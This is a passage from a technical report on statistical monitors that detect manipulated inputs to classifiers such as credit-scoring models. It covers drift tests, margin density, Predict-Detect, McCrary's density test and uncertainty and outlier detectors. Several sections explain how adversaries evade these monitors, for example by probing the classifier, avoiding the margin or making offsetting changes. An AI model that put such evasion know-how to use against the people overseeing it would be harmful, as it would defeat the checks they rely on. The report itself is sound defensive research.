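| KS statistic | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.019 | none |
| MMD², σ = 0.3 | 0.000007 | 0.000025 | about 0.00015 | none |

The distances in the table leave out chance variation in the counts.

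### Experiments with altered images

Later experiments on drift monitors followed the pattern of a 2018 study by Rabanser and colleagues, who altered a known share of otherwise ordinary data and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm. They trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then used the fast gradient sign method to turn 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images into adversarial examples. In other runs they added noise, rotated and shifted images, or removed images of one class. The monitors compared unaltered images with samples of 10 to 10,000 test images, at a significance level of 5%.

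The best method overall ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten class scores, with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of runs in which the method raised an alarm.

| Change to the test images | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Images of one class removed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
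| Small random noise | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large random noise | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Two image collections, three shares of affected images and five random splits of the data make 30 runs, so a rate of 0.43 would correspond to 13 alarms and have a standard error of about 0.09. The figures for adversarial examples are averages over all three shares, so they overstate the detection rate a lender should expect. Across all types of change, tests on 10,000 images fired in 66% of runs when 10% of the images were affected and in 86% when all of them were, compared with 25% and 64% for tests on 100 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit the 10% case better, and even 10% is ten times the share in the lending example.

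The experiment that removed one class may be a closer comparison. Each class makes up roughly a tenth of the images, so removing 10% of a class cuts the total by about 1%, and removing all of it cuts the total by about 10%. The monitor needed far more data to detect these changes than to detect adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method used to make those examples does not stop at the boundary, so the results are weak evidence about inputs just across it.

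The monitor also raised fewer alarms when it used only the predicted class instead of the ten scores. Across all changes, the share of alarms fell from 0.47 to 0.22 for 100 images and from 0.79 to 0.57 for 10,000. A lender that tracked only its approval rate would lose information in the same way. In both variants of the lending example, approvals rise from 45% to 46%, but the difference between two weeks has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points from chance alone.

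Some real differences are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differ, but that this did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Among other differences, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To separate harmless from harmful shifts, they trained a second classifier to tell old data from new, picked the cases it most confidently classified as new, and compared the original model's answers on these cases with the correct labels. They needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases. At that rate, an underwriter would read 10 to 100 files for a week of 10,000 applications.

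The group excluded worst-case attacks from its claims because any reduction gives many different inputs the same representation, so the inputs can change while the reduced data stays the same. More generally, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common detectors that compare two time windows miss some real drift.

### Batches of adversarial examples

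Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues had already used MMD to look for manipulation specifically in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They argued that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the training data, because the model would classify them correctly if they came from the distribution it had learned.

The argument assumes a model that makes no mistakes on ordinary data, but credit models make many, as the Lending Club study showed. When ordinary applications often get the wrong decision, a manipulated one can too without being unusual. Even where the two distributions differ, the argument does not establish by how much, so the difference has to be measured in experiments.

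Grosse and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits, Android malware and a medical dataset, using several methods of making adversarial examples. It flagged manipulated batches of between 10 and 100 inputs with high confidence, and 50 inputs were often enough. But its confidence fell as the number of manipulated inputs decreased, and it could not identify the manipulated ones. A random batch of 50 applications from variant A would contain an average of 0.5 altered applications. A batch of all 100 altered applications would be large enough, but assembling it would require already knowing which applications to reject.

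A lender can partly solve this problem by dividing its applications by branch, broker or website and testing each group separately. Suppose that all 100 altered applications in variant A came through one broker who submits 200 a week, and that the broker's other 100 have the usual mix of scores. Compared with an ordinary week for the whole pipeline, the broker's batch would have a KS statistic of about 0.28, above the critical value of about 0.10. This requires one more test for every broker and helps only if the manipulation is concentrated in one place.

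Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later work found their approach vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, although these take more computing. Researchers have nevertheless continued to study statistical tests for adversarial data, for instance in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *USAD* (2026).

### Fraud data with late outcomes

In image experiments, the correct labels are available from the start. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated the wait for outcomes using 590,540 online payments from a public fraud dataset covering 182 days. The first 30-day window served as the reference and as training data for a simple logistic regression, and five later windows were test periods. The monitors tracked the PSI of the scores and of 52 features, as well as the model's uncertainty.

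In one scenario, Solozobov added random noise to three features, increasing it from 0.3 times a feature's standard deviation in the first of five windows to 2.0 times in the last. The monitors reacted in all five windows, and did so again when Solozobov also changed the fraud labels. In a third scenario, Solozobov labeled a growing share of fraudulent payments "legitimate" and left the features unchanged. The recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last window, but the monitors reacted in none of the five. This result was certain in advance because identical features produce identical scores and monitor readings.

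The two perfect results are weaker than they look. Solozobov counted a detection when the combined reading fell at least 0.05 below the reading for the same window without added noise, but no lender has an unaltered copy of the current month for comparison. In addition, almost all of the early signal came from the features rather than the score. If we convert the published readings back into PSI, the score's PSI in the first test window rose only from 0.073 to 0.078, while the features' PSI went far beyond the monitor's maximum. Random noise is easy to detect in features because it can create values that rarely occur in real records, but a carefully altered loan application can avoid such values.

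The unaltered data may be more useful to a lender. Converted in the same way, the score PSI in the five windows without any injected change ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 and exceeded 0.1 in two of them. These figures are about 20 to 30 times the PSI in variant A, although they come from payments rather than loan applications, and comparing later months with the model's own training month may raise them. A lender with similar variation could not lower its alert level to 0.0034, because the alarm would go off every month. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual level in financial services and notes that it has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

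### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, studied a less artificial version of the third scenario. They trained a classifier on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict who had sought treatment. They then built a simulator that reproduced the patterns in the survey, and weakened one link over 20 steps. Simulated workers continued to report that their mental health interfered with their work, but this interference became less likely to lead them to seek treatment. The distributions of the features stayed the same throughout.

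The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Lafrance and colleagues report that none of the standard monitors gave a reliable alarm. One monitor tracked the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, across 22 features. It exceeded its alert level at 14 of the 21 measurements, including one at which precision was 0.80, slightly better than at the start. With samples of 500 and 22 features, chance can easily produce such alarms. KS tests on the features also gave scattered p-values below 0.05, but none would have survived a Bonferroni correction.

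In lending, a downturn in one industry could make its workers more likely to default before anything changes on their application forms. Manipulation can have the same effect. Suppose 100 honest applicants go to another lender, and 100 people with false incomes submit forms with the same figures. The lender's records for that week are identical to what they would have been if the honest applicants had stayed. A larger sample would reveal a small difference between two distributions, but here there is none, so no test on the records can detect the substitution at any sample size.

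The lender needs information from outside the records, and outcomes are the most direct source. Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a monitor that fires when precision falls by more than five percentage points. When outcomes were available immediately, it first fired at step 6. With a one-week delay it fired at step 10, and with a one-month delay it did not fire during the simulation, which covered about five weeks. A lender that has to wait a year for defaults would be much worse off.

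Solozobov recommends checking the truth periodically, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence that the organisation can tolerate. A lender can do some of this checking before any loan defaults by asking a random sample of applicants for payslips or bank statements. But small samples can miss rare manipulation. If 1% of applications contain false figures, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

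## Monitors that watch the cases nearest the threshold

A monitor that counts only the cases in a narrow range around the threshold can detect changes too small to detect by measuring the distance between whole distributions.

### Counting applications near the threshold

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the example depends on how many applications score below 0.50. This number is normally 5,500, and chance alone moves it by about 50 in a typical week, so the fall of 100 in both variants is only two standard deviations. The range from 0.50 to 0.60 normally holds 500 applications. If each of n applications has the same probability p of landing in a range, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the count is

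√(np(1 − p)).

With n = 10,000 and p = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 22, so the extra 100 applications in variant A put the local count about 4.6 standard deviations above the known baseline. The shift is the same size as before, but the local count leaves out the random variation from thousands of applications far from the threshold.

The result depends on which range the lender counts. The table gives each change in standard deviations in parentheses.

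| Count | Ordinary week | Standard deviation | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below, 0.40–0.50 | 500 | 22 | 400 (−4.6) | 400 (−4.6) |
| Just above, 0.50–0.60 | 500 | 22 | 600 (+4.6) | 500 (0) |
| Whole review band, 0.40–0.60 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 (0) | 900 (−3.3) |
| Just above minus just below | 0 | 32 | 200 (+6.3) | 100 (+3.2) |

A count of the whole review band misses variant A, because the altered applications never leave the band. The count just above the threshold misses variant B, because the altered applications skip that range. The count just below the threshold drops in both variants, but only because all the altered applications started there. If they had started at 0.30, that count would not have changed.

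If the lender sets the alarm at three standard deviations, weekly checks on one count would produce a false alarm about once in seven years. The count just above the threshold would raise an alarm in about 94% of weeks like variant A, and the count of the whole band would raise one in about 63% of weeks like variant B.

These figures assume that the lender knows the baseline exactly. If it instead compares one week's count with the previous week's, both counts vary by chance, so the 4.6 and 3.3 standard deviations fall to about 3.1 and 2.4.

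The independence assumption matters more, because applications can arrive in clusters, for instance when a broker submits a batch of similar clients. If they came in groups of five that always landed in the same range, the standard deviation would more than double and the 4.6 would fall to about 2.1. The underlying share also changes for ordinary reasons. If it typically varies by a tenth from week to week, the count just above the threshold has a standard deviation of about 55 instead of 22, so the increase in variant A is only 1.8 standard deviations and the fall in variant B is about 1.0. A lender should estimate the spread from its own past weeks instead of relying on the formula. It should also track shares rather than raw counts, since a week with 12,000 applications would put 600 in the upper range without any manipulation.

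Comparing the two sides of the threshold removes some of this variation. If the two counts are equal and a busy season raises both by a tenth, their difference stays at zero. Moving 31 applications from one side to the other would bring this difference to the usual 5% critical value, compared with about 193 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

### Margin density drift detection

A monitor can apply the same idea to a continuous stream of cases. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed margin density drift detection (MD3), which tracks the share of cases that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. MD3 is meant to reduce false alarms from changes that don't affect the classifier's accuracy, such as a shift in a feature that the model barely uses.

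Sethi and Kantardzic call the region of uncertainty the margin. For a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between the two classes, the margin is the strip where w·x + b lies between −1 and 1. For a classifier that gives probabilities, it contains the cases whose two class probabilities differ by at most a chosen amount. Some models, such as decision trees, may return only a class. For these, they train a group of models on random subsets of the features and place a case in the margin if the models disagree enough.

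MD3 updates its estimate of the margin density after every case:

MDₜ = λ · MDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · Sₜ,

where Sₜ is 1 if the new case falls in the margin and 0 otherwise. The constant λ equals (N − 1)/N, so with N = 2,500 each new case gets a weight of 1/2,500 and older cases gradually lose influence. None of this requires knowing the right decision.

The reference density and its normal spread come from the training data. Sethi and Kantardzic divide these data into parts, train on all but one, and measure the margin density on the remaining part, repeating this once for each part. MD3 raises an alert if the current density differs from the average by more than a set number of standard deviations, which was two in their experiments. It responds to falls as well as rises because drift can also move samples out of the margin.

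The operator asks for correct labels only after an alert, usually for the next N cases. If accuracy has dropped significantly, the operator retrains the model; otherwise, the alert counts as a false alarm. A lender would have to resolve the alert by checking documents, which may reveal false figures but not a change in how honest borrowers repay.

Sethi and Kantardzic first tested MD3 on six datasets, including bank marketing records and census data on income. Halfway through each stream, they swapped values among the most informative quarter of the features for one class. This cut accuracy on the census data from about 85% to 59%. In separate runs they did the same with the least informative quarter, which hardly affected accuracy on most datasets. They compared MD3 with a monitor that measures the Hellinger distance, another distance between distributions, on all features.

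Both monitors detected all six harmful changes. MD3 raised one false alarm in those runs, and the comparison monitor raised six. On the harmless changes, MD3 raised no alarms and the comparison monitor raised 12.

The next test used four streams of security data, covering spam, phishing pages and network intrusions. MD3 raised two false alarms and the comparison monitor raised seven. The claim that MD3 reduces false alarms by 71% is based on only these nine alarms, so the percentage is imprecise. MD3 needed labels for an average of 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the other monitor and 100% for one that tracked accuracy directly. Its classifiers were about one percentage point less accurate than those that used every label. The reduction in labelling was less consistent on two larger streams. MD3 halved the labelling on electricity price data, but on forest data it needed labels for 24–30%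 of cases, compared with 34% for the comparison monitor.

The default margin width would make MD3 useless in the lending example. Sethi and Kantardzic usually set the width at 0.5, which covers scores from 0.25 to 0.75. Both variants move applications only within this range, so the margin density would not change. With a width of 0.2, the margin would match the review band, and MD3 would respond to variant B but not to variant A. That is slightly narrower than the widths they recommend, which run from 0.25 to 0.75. They warn against very narrow margins because a width of 0.05 captured too few cases to detect the drift in the phishing data.

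They also describe a drift that MD3 misses. In a synthetic test, they changed all the features at once and moved cases away from the margin. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density of the support vector machine fell by only 0.05. They considered such changes rare in practice, but that is less reassuring if someone is making the changes on purpose.

### Drift that responds to the classifier

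A year later, *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) defined adversarial drift as a change that affects only the malicious cases, depends on the classifier in use, and is meant to make that classifier fail. An attacker uses trial cases to learn what the current classifier accepts, so if the lender replaces it, the attacker's next cases will change too. Ordinary drift, such as that caused by a recession, would happen whichever model the lender used.

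An attacker who has learned enough can also discard any case that seems likely to land in the margin. The remaining cases are well across the boundary, so the margin density stays normal.

The proposed defence, Predict-Detect, uses two classifiers. The designer ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to the two models. The prediction model makes every decision. The detection model also classifies every case, but its outputs stay hidden, and the monitor tracks how often the two models disagree. As in MD3, an unusual level of disagreement leads to a request for labels.

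Hiding the detection model could help, as a small example shows. Suppose legitimate cases have the features (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the prediction model uses both features, an attacker can learn by trial and error that both matter and submit (1, 1), which is identical to a legitimate case. If the prediction model uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so trials can't reveal that the second feature matters. An attacker who changes only the first feature gets past the prediction model, but the detection model still classifies the case as malicious.

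Sethi and Kantardzic tested the design on one synthetic dataset and three real ones, which contained mouse movements by humans and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten digits. They simulated the attacks themselves, since an attack has to respond to the classifier under test. The simulated attacker trained its own models on the results of its trials and used them to discard cases with a confidence below 0.8. Each stream had 20,000 cases, and the main attack began halfway through.

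MD3 detected none of the four attacks, and its classifiers did no better than classifiers that were never updated. Predict-Detect detected all four and needed labels for 2.5% to 5% of cases.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Accuracy over the stream | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 69–74% | 0% |
| MD3 | 0 of 4 | 69–74% | 0% |
| Predict-Detect | 4 of 4 | 85–97% | 2.5–5% |
| Accuracy tracking with every label | 4 of 4 | 94–98% | 100% |

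In a second experiment, the attacker made five attacks on each dataset and learned about the updated classifier before each new one. MD3 signalled four drifts across the 20 attacks. Predict-Detect signalled 20 when it redistributed the features after each attack, and 24 when it kept the original split.

The comparison favours Predict-Detect because the simulated attackers avoided the low-confidence regions that MD3 monitors but did not try to guess which features a hidden model might use. Such guesses are easy in lending. An applicant can know without probing a model that lenders prefer long credit histories and low debts, and could improve the hidden features along with the others.

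Malicious cases also made up half of each stream in these experiments. Suppose a lender's two models normally disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 applications. If all 100 altered applications caused new disagreements, the increase would be about 3.3 standard deviations, no larger than the change in the review band in variant B. The advantage of monitoring disagreements is that they could appear at any score the altered applications receive.

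The design also loses some accuracy because the prediction model uses only some of the features. When Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security datasets in half, a model using the weaker half lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on one spam dataset and 4.2 on phishing pages. They found that hiding a quarter of the features worked about as well as hiding half, but hiding only a tenth led to extra alarms on two of four datasets.

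Disagreement also helps decide which cases to check after an alarm. In a synthetic stream where 5% of cases were malicious, the researchers could label 25 of 500 cases. In a random sample, 4% of cases were malicious. When they took up to half of the sample from cases on which the models disagreed, the figure rose to 48%. A lender with two models could use the same rule to choose which applicants to ask for payslips.

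In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk later extended the term "adversarial concept drift" to false data that an attacker injects to corrupt a model as it updates. The attacker may want to trigger needless retraining, delay a necessary update, or use up the labeling budget. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish such attacks from real changes, and they propose a neural network that learns the normal pattern of the stream while limiting the influence of corrupted cases. This differs from getting individual cases approved, but the two problems can interact. If a lender retrains automatically after an alarm, someone who can provoke alarms may also be able to influence the next model.

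### The density test at a cutoff

Economists can test for manipulation without an earlier reference period or a second model. They often estimate a programme's effect by comparing people who just qualified with people who just missed out, a method called regression discontinuity. The comparison can mislead if people can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, uses a medical trial to illustrate the problem. A doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give those in room A a drug and those in room B a placebo. If patients find out, some will move to room A, and the doctor could notice the crowding. Similarly, a surplus of cases just above a cutoff and a shortage just below it suggest that people have moved across it.

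The test has two steps. The researcher first draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which includes scores from both sides of the cutoff. The second step fits a straight line to the heights of the bars on each side, giving more weight to those near the cutoff, and extends both lines to the cutoff itself. If f₊ is the height that the upper line reaches and f₋ the height that the lower line reaches, the size of the jump is

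θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.

If θ is zero, there is no jump. The researcher divides the estimate of θ by its standard error to judge whether chance could explain the estimate.

The lending example has only broad ranges of scores, but these are enough for a rough version of the test. In variant A, the estimate is ln(600/400) = 0.41, about 6.3 standard errors from zero, so the density is 50% higher just above the threshold than just below. In variant B, it is ln(500/400) = 0.22, or about 3.3 standard errors. The full test also allows for a slope. If the number of applications normally rose smoothly from 450 in the lower range to 550 in the upper one, the rough version would show a jump of 0.20, while the full test's two fitted lines would meet at the threshold and show no jump.

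McCrary applied the test to popular elections to the US House of Representatives and to votes on bills inside the House. The elections showed no significant jump where the Democratic share of the vote passes 50%, as one would expect if neither party can control the count precisely. There was strong evidence of a jump in the votes on bills, where members can make agreements beforehand and see whether their colleagues keep them.

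### New York's Regents examinations

Teachers caused such a pile-up in scores on the Regents Examinations, New York's high-school exit exams. Students generally needed 65 points out of 100 to pass, and teachers at their own schools marked the exams. State rules required schools to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, so teachers knew which students had narrowly failed and had a chance to award the missing points.

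In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied test scores in New York City. Unusually few scores fell just below the passing cutoffs, and unusually many fell at or just above them. To estimate how many scores teachers had changed, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution away from the cutoffs and used it to predict the counts near them. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

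The jump alone could not prove that teachers were responsible. A conversion table that turns several raw totals into a score of 65, for example, could also create one. Stronger evidence came from reforms that began in 2011, when the state ended the second marking. The city later stopped schools from marking their own students' papers, and after these changes the manipulation disappeared, although the pass mark still mattered to students.

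A lender could run a similar comparison by temporarily preventing staff from editing application forms after they see a provisional score. If those edits are why applications pile up just above 0.50, the pile-up should disappear. Staff edits may be a more likely cause than applicants' own misstatements, because most applicants do not know their score or the threshold.

### Harmless jumps and manipulation that leaves none

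A jump can have an innocent cause. A lender's website might tell rejected applicants that repaying $1,000 would be enough for approval. If many repaid exactly that amount and applied again, their scores would cluster just above the threshold. Decision-tree models can also produce jumps without anyone changing anything, because their scores move in steps. A lender can check for this by comparing the current jump with the one in earlier, verified data.

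McCrary gives an example in which manipulation does not harm the researcher's estimate. Teachers add points to some students who narrowly failed, perhaps to reduce the size of summer-school classes, but choose these students at random. The density of scores jumps at the pass mark, yet the students on either side remain comparable. A lender would still object to this kind of manipulation, because random favours would lead to loans that its policy does not allow.

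Manipulation can also leave the density smooth. McCrary's test works best if everyone moves scores in the same direction. In another of his examples, teachers fail some students who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number who would be harmed by it, so the two movements cancel out. An employee at a lender could likewise lift 100 favoured applicants over the threshold and push 100 others below it, leaving 500 applications in each range as before.

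Applicants who cannot aim precisely may not create a jump at the threshold. If thousands of people overstate their income by various amounts without knowing their scores, the whole distribution of scores moves upwards but can remain smooth at 0.50. McCrary calls this partial manipulation. It rarely biases economists' comparisons, but a lender would still approve people on false information. Inputs that move from far below the threshold to far above it can also escape the test, since they leave the counts just above and below it unchanged.

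Finally, a test that finds no significant jump may have too few cases to detect one. Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed data from 36 publications and ran 45 tests for manipulation. In more than 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a density 50% higher just above the cutoff than just below. With 500 applications on each side, the pipeline in the example could rule out jumps above about 13% at the 95% confidence level if the estimated jump were exactly zero. A smaller lender with 50 on each side could rule out only jumps above about 48%, so it could miss a pile-up nearly as large as the one in variant A.

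## Detectors that score one input at a time

Single-input detectors can raise an alarm on the first manipulated case. Most use either an uncertainty score, which measures how close the classifier came to choosing another class, or an outlier score, which measures how much the input differs from the training data.

### Uncertainty scores

The simplest uncertainty score is the highest class probability, which is the probability of the class that the classifier chooses. It is 0.52 for an application scored at 0.52 and 0.90 for one scored at 0.10, since a 10% chance of approval leaves 90% for rejection. The detector raises an alarm when this number is low. Another common choice is entropy,

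H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. It is 0.69 for a score of 0.52, 0.65 for a score of 0.65 and 0.20 for a score of 0.95.

With two classes, both measures rank applications in the same order, because each depends only on how far the score is from 0.50. A detector that flags every application with a highest class probability below 0.60 would therefore flag exactly the applications in the lender's review band. In the worked example, it would flag all 100 altered applications in variant A and none in variant B.

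Other methods compare the outputs of several models. An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Its disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models both give an application 0.50, the disagreement is zero because both rate the case as evenly balanced. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.50 but the disagreement is 0.49. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar range of predictions from a single network by running it several times and switching off random parts each time.

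*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the distance from the input to the decision boundary as the measure of confidence. This can help with neural networks, which may give a confident score to an input near the boundary. Together with a matching training procedure, this measure reduced one standard measure of undetected mistakes in image classification by up to 22% compared with earlier methods. However, these were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can increase the distance by pushing an input further past the boundary.

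### Outlier scores

An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it, can serve as an outlier detector. If a developer trains it on ordinary applications, it learns to rebuild the combinations of values that usually occur. For an application with a very high income and almost no spending, the rebuilt figures may differ noticeably from the originals, and the size of the difference is the outlier score.

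Other detectors use the classifier's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally on the way from input to output. They compare the activations for a new input with those for the training data. One way to do this is to compute the Mahalanobis distance from the activations:

d = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here a is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average of these lists over training cases of the predicted class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how they are correlated. Logistic regression has no internal activations, so a lender that uses it would have to measure the distance in the features.

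### Comparing detectors by AUC

AUC is the usual measure for comparing detectors. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated input a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate manipulated inputs as less suspicious than ordinary ones. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because it also equals the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

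In the lending example, if scores are spread evenly within each range of the table, the highest class probability has an AUC of 0.95 for variant A and 0.82 for variant B, compared with an ordinary week. If the altered applications had scored above 0.90, the AUC would be only 0.13, because most ordinary applications would look more uncertain than the altered ones.

For variant B, a detector with its cut-off at the edge of the review band misses all 100 cases, despite the respectable 0.82. To catch them, the lender would have to flag every application that scores from 0.30 to 0.70, which is 2,600 in an ordinary week. A tester should therefore also report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the lender can handle.

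### The AmbiGuess comparison

Weiss and colleagues used AUC to compare 16 detectors on four types of difficult image. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing.

The researchers generated the ambiguous images with their own tool, AmbiGuess. For each pair of classes, such as the digits 3 and 8, they trained autoencoders on images of those two classes only. Each autoencoder compresses an image to two numbers, a point on a plane. A second network, the discriminator, steers the training so that the two classes form separate clusters. Decoding a point between the clusters produces an image with features of both classes.

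The discriminator also estimates the probability of each class at every point. Weiss and colleagues kept a test image only if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so a split of 0.60 to 0.40 qualified but 0.70 to 0.30 did not. They sampled more heavily where a small step changed the image a lot, which made the images more varied. They produced 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images for each collection.

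Classifiers that had seen such images in training picked the more probable class only about half the time. The two classes they rated most likely were the intended pair for 95% of the digits and 87% of the clothing images. The researchers looked through 300 images from each collection and found few bad digits, but the clothing images were often overlays of two items, such as a shoe and a bag, that would not appear in a real photograph.

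The other three types of input were easier to obtain:

- adversarial images from four attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool
- corrupted images, with distortions that leave the right label unchanged
- invalid images, made by giving clothing to the digit classifiers and digits to the clothing classifiers

Eleven of the 16 detectors used a network's output probabilities from one ordinary run, from Monte Carlo dropout or from an ensemble of 20 models. A twelfth, Dissector, checked whether the network's earlier layers supported its final answer. The other four detected outliers, one with an autoencoder and three with measures based on activations. The table gives the AUC for some of the 16, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second.

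| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |
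| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

In the first two columns, the highest class probability did very well on ambiguous images and much worse on adversarial ones, while the Mahalanobis detector did the opposite. Ambiguous images split the classifier's probability between two classes, which is what an uncertainty score measures. They did not look like outliers because the researchers had deliberately included similar images in the training data. The classifier can give a fairly confident answer on an adversarial image even when the activations inside the network are unusual.

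The Mahalanobis detector's 0.31 means that it rated ambiguous images as more typical than ordinary ones, possibly because images from an autoencoder vary less than real handwriting and so lie closer to the average. The figure would probably have been higher if the classifiers had not been trained on ambiguous images. But the study's design is the relevant one for a lender, because past applications include many borderline cases.

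Ensemble disagreement was also weaker than entropy on ambiguous images, especially those of clothing. If an image is half shoe and half bag, and all 20 models assign equal probability to each, their disagreement is low.

A tester who used only AmbiGuess images would choose the detector based on the highest class probability and reject the Mahalanobis detector, which was far better at catching adversarial images. A tester who used only adversarial images would choose the Mahalanobis detector and never learn that it misses ambiguous ones. No detector in the study did well on every kind of input. Even the autoencoder, which was nearly perfect at spotting clothing among digits, did no better than chance at spotting digits among clothing, apparently because a network that can rebuild complex pictures can also rebuild simple ones.

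Weiss and colleagues warn that the results for uncertainty scores depend heavily on the attack. A minimal change leaves the classifier close to a tie, so these scores detect it easily. A stronger attack could push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%, which would make the scores useless. The study's figures of 0.79 and 0.61 each combine all four attacks, so they do not separate inputs just across the decision boundary from those well across it.

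### Later tests on larger images

The 2022 AmbiGuess study used images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its appendix lists identical average results for all four network designs, so those averages cannot show whether the design matters. Later work has used larger images and newer models, and some of it reports results for each attack separately.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 16 detectors that developers can add to a trained classifier. OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The table gives the AUC of two of the detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepFool produced the inputs just across the boundary, and projected gradient descent produced those well across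 it.

| Attack | Highest class probability, CIFAR-10 | Highest class probability, ImageNet | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

On ImageNet, the highest class probability ranked almost every image pushed well across the boundary as less suspicious than ordinary photographs, as Weiss and colleagues had warned. Reversing the detector to flag unusually confident answers would turn the 0.04 into 0.96. But the reversed detector would miss the DeepFool images, and an attacker could stop at an ordinary level of confidence, such as 0.65 for a loan application.

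The Mahalanobis detector also has a weakness that did not show in the AmbiGuess results. It detected ImageNet images pushed well across the boundary almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the DeepFool images, perhaps because their small changes left the activations close to normal. The detector based on the highest class probability did only slightly better on the DeepFool images, probably because a network choosing among 1,000 classes is often uncertain about ordinary photographs too. This one misclassified 24% of them. A test that used only projected gradient descent would therefore not have shown that both detectors handle DeepFool badly.

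Newer models can show the same false confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examined CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. On most of the 16 datasets, strong attacks made more of its predictions wrong while lowering their entropy, which made the model appear more certain.

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used detectors for the slightly different task of sorting test inputs so that misclassified ones come first. Their measure is about 50 for a random order and higher for a better one. When half the inputs came from a mix of five attacks, the score for sorting by highest class probability fell from 84 to 52 on Fashion-MNIST and from 89 to 50 on photographs of house numbers. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it fell only from 87 to 84.

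The ImageNet figure is weak evidence of how well the score would detect successful attacks. Even a perfect order cannot give a figure above 100 minus half the percentage of inputs the model misclassifies. The best method in the study reached 85 on this set, so the model can have misclassified at most 30% of it. About half of the adversarial images, or more, must therefore have failed to fool the model.

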